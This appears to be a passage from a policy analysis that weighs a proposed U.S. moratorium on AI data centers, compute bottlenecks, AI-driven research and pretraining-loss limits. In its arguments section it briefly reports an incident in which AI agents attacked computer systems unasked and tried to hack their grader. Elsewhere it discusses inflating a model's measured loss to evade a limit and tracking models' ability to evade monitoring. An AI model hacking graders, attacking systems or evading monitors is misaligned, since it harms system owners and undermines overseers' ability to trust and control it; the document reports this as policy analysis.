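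Barnett's totals leave out failed experiments, most later full-scale tests, reinforcement learning, and anything that closed companies kept secret. The compute behind a successful method could therefore be many times the published figure. But researchers short of chips would probably plan more carefully and stop bad experiments sooner.

The Transformer shows how Barnett and Gundlach et al. can both be right. Its inventors needed only eight chips, but most of its benefit came from the much larger training runs that followed. Researchers might keep finding good ideas during a long compute shortage but have to wait for more compute to get the full benefit.

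### When AI does the research

The strongest reason to doubt the model is that AI has begun to do AI research. Whitfill and colleagues state that their assumptions rule out a software-only singularity, the runaway software progress that Forethought examined. If one occurred, halving the growth of computing would no longer halve the pace of progress.

Some evidence suggests that AI has started to speed up AI development. METR estimated in November 2026 that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in the past, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues calculate in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026) that AI alone had made progress about 1.7 times as fast. Mowshowitz reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) that METR also saw no bottleneck or sharp drop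 in returns that would stop further acceleration.

Outsiders can't check much of this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, as METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses. *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a discussion thread on LessWrong, offers another explanation. OpenAI's rate of progress doubled in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models, and Anthropic's doubled in late 2025. Each company sped up once, so Anthropic may have got the same benefit from reinforcement learning a year later. In that case, AI systems doing research would have contributed little to the speedup.

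AI is also less useful in everyday research than benchmarks suggest. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares internal data from OpenAI and Google with time horizons extrapolated from METR's tests. At 80% reliability, the extrapolation gives 26.7 hours for the best models in September, while OpenAI's data give about 12 minutes. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff considered none of the designs useful, according to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026). AI that writes code quickly but chooses experiments badly would increase the demand for compute, because more of the experiments would be wasted.

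Automating AI research could make progress depend less on computing if the AI systems doing the research find improvements that need few experiments, but it could increase that dependence if the number of these systems becomes the main limit on research, because they run on chips too. A company that loses a tenth of its computing could then run a tenth fewer experiments and a tenth fewer AI researchers.

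Extending Whitfill and colleagues' model shows how this might work. Suppose AI does all the research labor, and its amount is proportional to compute multiplied by efficiency, since better methods let the same chips do more thinking. With labor's weight at 0.67 and λ/β at 0.95, the steady growth of efficiency becomes

0.95/(1 − 0.67 × 0.95) = 2.6 times the growth of compute

instead of 0.95 times. With compute growing 2.6-fold a year, the time horizon would double about every five months instead of every ten. But progress would still be proportional to the growth of compute. Losing a tenth of capacity would still cost 40 days in the long run, although more progress would normally happen in those 40 days.

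The result would be very different if 0.67 × 0.95 were replaced by a number above 1. Each improvement would then help AI researchers find the next one faster, so progress would accelerate even with a fixed stock of chips. If research speeds up no more than in proportion to compute, 10% fewer chips would lengthen the process by at most about 11%, or about 40 days for a process that would have taken a year. Halving the growth of computing would matter much less than in the original model, because the acceleration would not depend on that growth.

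Nobody has measured this feedback well enough to know which case applies. In its February review, Epoch AI leaned towards strong compute bottlenecks but still gave about a 15% chance to a 100,000-fold improvement in software within a year. The METR assessment, nine months later, makes fast automation more plausible. A METR employee quoted by Don't Worry About the Vase said a large part of the acceleration seems to come from using compute more efficiently, not from having more of it. The faster fall in OpenAI's pretraining loss is weaker evidence, since the company may have been catching up.

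Lifland and colleagues expect that in 2027 an AI company could replace the world's best human researchers with AI, unless developers deliberately slow down. Most large data centers refused at the end of 2026 could not have opened before 2028. If the forecast is right, refusing them would not delay that milestone, but it would reduce the number of AI researchers that companies could run afterwards.

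### What a data shortage would change

In the model, better data raises A, and the amount of data affects e. When a developer makes an AI model larger without adding training text, as Meta did with Llama 3.1, each increase in compute helps less.

The first effect could be large. Whitfill and colleagues estimate that efficiency has improved about 3.5-fold a year, though the 95% interval runs from about 2-fold to 37-fold. If data accounts for two thirds of that improvement, as it did in Patel and Han's small experiments, and data stopped improving, efficiency would improve only about 1.5-fold a year. With training compute still growing 2.6-fold a year, the time horizon would grow 38% more slowly, and every later milestone would take 1.6 times as long to reach. That slowdown is smaller than the one from halving the growth of computing, but of the same order of magnitude.

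A shortage of text alone would not have this effect, because much of the improvement comes from better data selection, synthetic data and RL tasks. The first sign of a shortage would probably be a lower e. If e fell permanently by a fifth, the horizon would grow a fifth more slowly, and developers would need faster growth in compute to keep the old pace.

A data shortage could also make a delayed data center slow AI more. If data currently improves without extra compute and all other progress depends on compute, then compute drives 62% of progress, and losing a tenth of capacity delays AI by 25 days. If data stopped improving, all remaining progress would depend on compute, and the same loss would delay AI by 40 days. Developers use compute to write synthetic data and test which text works best, so the delay is probably already closer to 40 days.

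## What a national moratorium would do, and the arguments for and against it

A developer who loses a vote in one county can try another, but Congress could block construction in all of them. The *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), which Senator Bernie Sanders introduced in the U.S. Senate on March 25 as S. 4214, would stop work on AI data centers throughout the United States until Congress passed laws regulating AI. Most local moratoriums only give officials time to write development standards. This bill has a larger aim, which Sanders's office described in *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act* as "a reasonable pause to the development of AI".

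### Which sites the bill covers

Under the bill, a site is an AI data center if its owner uses it to develop or run AI models "at scale", which the bill does not define. A site also qualifies, whatever its use, if it can draw more than 20 megawatts and has either liquid cooling or racks that can each receive at least 20 kilowatts. Two servers with eight H100 chips each draw about 20 kilowatts, so almost any large site designed for AI would qualify. An ordinary data center with low-power, air-cooled racks could still go ahead if nobody ran AI models in it at scale.

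The bill has no exemption for sites under construction. From the day it became law, construction and upgrading could not "commence or proceed", so crews would have to stop work on half-finished buildings. Local moratoriums, by contrast, seldom stop projects once construction has begun. Developers had 56.7 GW under construction in the United States in November 2026.

The ban on upgrading is harder to interpret because the bill doesn't define "upgrading". Its definition of a data center includes equipment such as server racks, so swapping old racks for newer ones probably counts as an upgrade, and filling the empty half of a finished building might count as construction. Replacing a broken chip with an identical one presumably wouldn't count as either.

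The Department of Energy could inspect sites and issue subpoenas, and it would publish quarterly reports on each data center's power, water, noise and finances. The bill sets no fine for building during the moratorium, though the department could make later permits depend on compliance.

### What would end the pause

The moratorium would last until Congress had passed laws that met every condition in the bill and one of those laws expressly lifted the ban. Those laws would have to require the federal government to approve AI products before their release, and include policies to prevent AI from displacing workers and to share the companies' wealth with the public. Under the laws, new data centers could not raise consumers' electricity bills, worsen climate change or take subsidies. They would have to create union jobs, and affected communities could reject them.

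Some of these conditions would be hard to meet. A data center that burns gas adds at least slightly to climate change, and economists could argue for years about whether a policy prevents job losses. Either chamber of Congress could prolong the moratorium by blocking the follow-up laws, as the Texas Senate might do with Hinojosa's freeze. A later Congress could also repeal the moratorium without meeting any of the conditions.

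The Senate sent the bill to its commerce committee, and the Associated Press judged it unlikely to advance in either chamber, in a report carried in PBS's *Ocasio-Cortez and Sanders push bill to impose AI data center moratorium* (2026). Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez introduced a House version in June. It had nine cosponsors, according to her office's *Ocasio-Cortez Introduces House Version of the AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026). All nine were Democrats, Broadband Breakfast reported in *Ocasio-Cortez Introduces AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026).

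The idea gained support after the November elections. Josh Hawley, a Republican senator from Missouri, urged his party to act on a moratorium before it loses its Senate majority, according to Newsweek's *Who are Josh Hawley's allies in national data center moratorium?* (2026). Days later, leading and incoming House Democrats also called for a national moratorium, according to Times Republican's *Some US House Dems urge a national moratorium* (2026). But politicians who want a moratorium may not support this bill, which includes an export ban and conditions on jobs. Unfinished bills also lapse when the current Congress ends on January 3, 2027, so the sponsors will have to reintroduce theirs. President Trump, who sees AI as critical to the economy and national security according to Fortune (2026), could veto any moratorium Congress passes.

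### The alternatives it would close

Local refusals have barely reduced total capacity because developers had other options. The bill would remove most of them.

| Way to replace lost capacity | After a local refusal | Under S. 4214 |
|---|---|---|
| Build in another town or state | Open | Closed |
| Add buildings on approved land | Open | Closed, even if work has begun |
| Put newer chips in an existing building | Open | Probably closed, depending on what "upgrading" means |
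| Divide the work among several small sites | Open | Closed if the sites run AI at scale |
| Build abroad | Open, subject to export licenses | Closed to American hardware in countries without comparable laws |
| Rent chips away from other users | Open | Open |
| Find more efficient methods | Open | Open |

The bill differs from an ordinary building ban mainly in its export ban. The Commerce Department would have to block exports of computing hardware for AI use to any country without laws comparable to those the bill requires of Congress. Probably no country has laws that broad, so at first the ban would cover Britain and the United Arab Emirates as well as China, though chips already running abroad would keep running. Factories in Taiwan make most of Nvidia's chips, so the ban would need to apply to chips made abroad with American technology, as some existing export controls do.

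American companies could also keep training new models at their existing sites. *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (机器之心, 2026) reports that Sam McCandlish, Anthropic's chief architect, said most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10^26 FLOP each to train. Colossus 2 could finish a run of that size in under three days if every chip there worked on it at the speed assumed earlier for one H100. Companies could therefore still train the next few frontier models under a moratorium, but it would limit how many experiments they could run to improve them.

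Renting chips away from other users would help frontier labs only briefly. Even if OpenAI and Anthropic bought up four fifths of the world's AI compute, they would gain about one year of growth at Anthropic's recent rate.

By a rough calculation, a national moratorium would have a much larger effect than any local one. About 38 GW of the roughly 50 GW of data center capacity due to open worldwide in 2027 is in the United States. If the bill stopped all of that and nobody replaced it abroad, the world's computing power would grow about 1.4-fold in a year instead of 2.6-fold. A capability otherwise due in one year would then take almost three years if progress depended entirely on growing compute, and about a year and a half if only half of it did. Frontier developers would be delayed less at first, because they could outbid others for computing power.

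### Arguments for slowing AI this way

Data centers are hard to hide, so an inspector can check whether a company has stopped building them without reading its code or trusting its staff. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) describes data centers as the most visible form that AI takes in many communities, and the largest can be seen in satellite images. Those images don't show whether a finished data center is used to train models or serve customers, but a construction ban would apply to both.

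A construction ban would also affect research, because fewer chips would mean fewer experiments as well as smaller training runs. Barnett found that many past inventions needed little computing, which weakens this argument somewhat.

Whether slower progress is worthwhile depends on how people use the extra time. Amodei (2026) argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that a pause in 2023 would have accomplished little because models were then too weak to show the behavior that worries safety researchers. Current models do show it. In what Amodei calls the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident, a swarm of AI agents attacked computer systems without being asked to and tried to hack the program grading their work. He believes that an extra year or two of safety research before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk of disaster. He doesn't propose a moratorium on data centers,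 but supporters of one can use the same argument.

A first restraint might also make later ones easier. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) make this argument for a limit on training in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*. They think the limit has serious gaps, but that companies could build on a standard once one existed. Sanders's bill goes further and makes later laws a condition for resuming construction. But a moratorium could also make later restraints harder, if legislators felt they had dealt with AI or if an unpopular moratorium discredited the next proposal. Larsen and colleagues think the benefit of having a standard most likely outweighs the risk that a weak measure crowds out better ones.

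### Better methods and stored chips

A moratorium would not restrict improvements in AI methods. For that reason, a METR employee quoted in Don't Worry About the Vase thinks pretraining loss is a much better basis for slowing AI than the amount of compute. One reply is that researchers need chips both to find better methods and to benefit from them.

That reply fails if AI systems learn to improve AI with very few experiments. Lifland and colleagues expect AI to match the best human researchers in 2027, too soon for refusing a new site to matter. But the federal bill would also stop data centers due to open that year, so if Congress passed it early enough, it could still reduce the computing available when AI reaches that level.

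Another objection is that a moratorium stores up progress for later, which forecasters call an overhang. Suppose a capability is three years away. A moratorium halves the pace of progress for two years, and when it ends, companies catch up at twice the normal pace. The capability still arrives after three years, but progress in the third year is twice as fast as it would have been. If companies caught up at only one and a half times the normal pace, the capability would be four months late.

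For data centers, the overhang would be chips in warehouses and half-finished buildings. Owners could switch on the chips only as fast as they finished the buildings and connected the power. Nearly complete sites might open within months of the moratorium's end, while new ones would take about two years. Chip makers would also probably produce less if their American customers had nowhere to put the chips and the export ban closed most other markets. A jump in computing would therefore be slower than a jump from unused methods, because a company can use those methods in its next training run.

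Larsen and colleagues point out that almost every way of slowing AI creates an overhang. They think the overhang does net harm only if the harm from faster progress afterwards outweighs the benefit of the time gained, and that governments can reduce the harm by lifting limits gradually. S. 4214 has no provision for doing that and would keep the whole ban in force until Congress ended it.

### Who would gain from scarce computing

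Some of the bill's critics are on the left. Jacobin's *Democratic Governance of AI Is the Real Solution* calls a moratorium on AI data centers "a terrible idea" because it would probably increase the concentration of wealth that its supporters want to stop. The article argues for democratic oversight of AI development instead.

The economics support this concern, because existing data centers would become more valuable and their owners could raise chip rents, which rose in 2026 even with record construction. Large companies with long leases would keep their capacity, but a start-up would have to rent at the new price and could not build its own site.

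Supporters can reply that few newcomers could compete at the frontier anyway, since the largest sites cost tens of billions of dollars. The bill also requires companies to share AI's wealth before construction resumes. But rents would rise as soon as the moratorium began, while the wealth-sharing laws might take years. A tax on data center owners' extra profits, which the bill doesn't include, would answer the objection better.

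### Competition with China

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) calls stopping or pausing AI "both infeasible and undesirable", mainly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. Amodei adds that AI has great benefits and that developers can build it safely. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) complains that Amodei asserts this optimism more than he argues for it.

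China starts well behind the United States in computing. If its largest sites grew 2.6-fold a year while American ones stopped growing, China would need almost three years to close the 14-fold gap between Huawei's Horinger site and Colossus 2. But the American lead in model capability seems to be only months. American companies would keep improving their models during a moratorium, but more slowly, and that lead could shrink well before China caught up in computing.

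The export ban would protect part of America's lead over China. China lacks the laws that the bill demands, so it could no longer legally buy American AI chips. Huawei makes far too few chips to replace them. Foreign data centers that rent computing to Chinese companies would also have trouble expanding. However, smuggling would become more profitable, and American allies would lose access to chips unless they passed comparable laws. A construction ban without the export ban would help China much more, because the chips meant for American sites would go abroad.

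Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, agrees that China matters but draws the opposite conclusion. Lifland thinks making superintelligent AI safe will take many years of slower progress, far longer than the American lead, so the United States needs a deal with China. Lifland would pause AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States is serious, and then negotiate. If the talks failed because China was determined to race, American companies would resume development, but only as fast as they needed to stay ahead.

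A halt to construction would be a credible signal in that China could check it by satellite, but S. 4214 is poorly suited to this strategy. Only Congress can end the moratorium, so negotiators could not offer to lift it in return for a Chinese concession or end it quickly if the talks failed. The bill's conditions on subsidies and union labor also have nothing to do with an agreement on AI safety.

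The prospects for a deal with China are mixed. *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (The Star, 2026) reports that the president turned down proposals for cooperation, but Amodei credits the White House with setting up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. Amodei and Lifland disagree largely about how much time safety research needs. If a year or two is enough, the United States could perhaps manage a moratorium alone, but if the research takes many years, no American moratorium would be enough without China.

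### The cost of later benefits

Slower AI would delay medical and economic benefits as well as risks. Amodei believes AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years, and mentions a father who died of a disease that became curable only a few years later. If that forecast is right, many people would die because of a two-year delay. Amodei still favors slowing down, because a serious loss of control over AI could do damage that later cures would not make up for.

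This objection is stronger against a data center moratorium than against a limit on training, because data centers also run finished models. So far, AI companies short of chips have limited their customers' use while continuing to release new models, so hospitals and laboratories might lose service before frontier research slowed much. Today's uses would mostly survive, because the same work needs less and less computing. New uses that need a lot of computing, such as agents that work for hours on a research problem, would be affected more.

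### What each group of supporters would accept

Many people support a moratorium for reasons other than slowing AI. Ocasio-Cortez argues for the bill by citing government surveillance, sexual deepfakes and electricity costs. Each of these concerns would need a different remedy.

People worried about electricity prices could get what they want without a moratorium. Fortune reports that rising prices helped Democrats win elections in Georgia, Virginia and New Jersey in 2025. In February 2026, Hawley and the Democratic senator Richard Blumenthal introduced the GRID Act, which would require data centers to have their own power source so that other customers don't pay for it. In March, Trump invited technology companies to the White House to make a similar commitment voluntarily. These measures could work against people who want to slow AI, because a company that generates its own power can often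 open a site sooner.

Residents who object to water use could accept a different cooling system or a smaller site. Those who object to noise or the loss of farmland would be satisfied if the data center moved to another county. A union might drop its opposition in return for jobs. The frontier AI developer would still get its computing in each case, possibly at a higher price.

People who want slower AI would consider a moratorium a success only if it delayed frontier models or gave researchers more time to make them safe. They would see no improvement in a quiet data center that used little water and paid all its own costs.

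A national halt could unite these groups while it lasted, but they would disagree about when to end it. To keep them together, S. 4214 makes every group's demand a condition for ending the halt. AI companies could weaken the coalition by meeting the cheaper demands. In Saline Township, Michigan, for example, the payments that settled the dispute were a tiny part of the project's cost.

### Limits on models instead of buildings

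A more direct way to slow AI is to limit the models. In November 2026 Pachocki proposed that developers agree on common limits based on pretraining loss and other measurements. Developers would promise not to train past each limit until they reached a concrete milestone in understanding and monitoring AI behavior. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, supports the idea. Ajeya Cotra of METR calls perplexity, another way of expressing loss, "a natural metric" for such limits.

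Such a limit could take effect immediately, rather than only when the delayed data centers would have opened. Companies could keep serving customers and adding chips, and lift the limit as soon as they reached the milestone. They already measure loss, and as Kaplan says, they can use it to forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining.

Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied in December that a limit on loss has three drawbacks. One is that it misses progress from reinforcement learning. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than OpenAI's reasoning model o3 but scored 137 on Anthropic's internal measure of capability, compared with 149 for o3, according to 凤凰网科技's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026). A limit on loss could have stopped GPT-4.5 while allowing o3, the more capable model.

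Kaplan also warns that a company could easily make its model's loss look worse. Larsen and colleagues give the extreme example of a model that never produces the letter Z, which would have infinite loss on any text containing that letter but could still be extremely capable. A subtler change would also be easy. Suppose a model has a loss of 0.69, about the level at which Pachocki expects further transformative capabilities. If its developer made it give the correct token a probability of one in a million in one case out of 200, its average loss would rise to about 0.76, roughly that of OpenAI's models from earlier in 2026. Auditors would have to inspect the training program and data, and perhaps train the model a little further to reveal what it could do.

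Kaplan's third concern is that a cap on pretraining would push companies to put more effort into RL, which he thinks is more likely to make models act against people's intentions. Anthropic has thousands of RL environments and has evidence that flawed ones contributed to some recent incidents. Lorica adds that companies could use the waiting time to find better ways to train. Larsen and colleagues think today's pretrained models may already be good enough for RL and other later training to produce a superhuman AI researcher. They still favor Pachocki's limit, but would also restrict research into pretraining methods.

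Pretraining, RL and experiments all need chips, so a shortage of data centers would not favor RL in the same way. It could still shift effort toward whichever gave the most capability per chip. Ho suggests that better RL environments might bring rapid progress with little extra compute. If so, a moratorium could have some of the side effect that Kaplan fears.

| | Data center moratorium | Limit on pretraining loss |
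|---|---|---|
| What it restricts | New computing for every purpose | Better pretrained models |
| When it takes effect | As buildings fail to open | At the next large training run |
| Who can check it | Anyone with satellite images, for construction | Auditors with access to the company |
| Main gap | Better methods and existing chips | RL and manipulation of the measure |
| Effect on current users | Higher prices or limits on use | Little |

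Limits on AI models depend on inspection inside the companies that build them. Amodei wants outside evaluators to work in each company with nearly the same access as employees, and Anthropic already has some. He also wants laws that set speed limits to prevent AI from improving itself without adequate human control. He thinks some forms of coordination need government support because companies that agreed on limits among themselves could run into legal trouble. Pachocki's proposal doesn't name anyone to judge whether a company has kept to the limit.

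Companies have started to act voluntarily on a small scale. In September 2026 six companies signed a White House accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Anthropic has since disclosed that it voluntarily delayed training, according to Lotz (2026), *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*. But any limit would have to apply to models that companies keep for their own use. Anthropic's loss record includes three unreleased models from August, September and November, and the November model is clearly more capable than anything the company has released.

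Alongside loss, Kaplan would track a model's overall capability after all its training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much it speeds up AI research. Tracking these would catch gains from RL, but a company can measure them fully only after it has trained the model. By then the most it can do is restrict the model's use and delay the next one.
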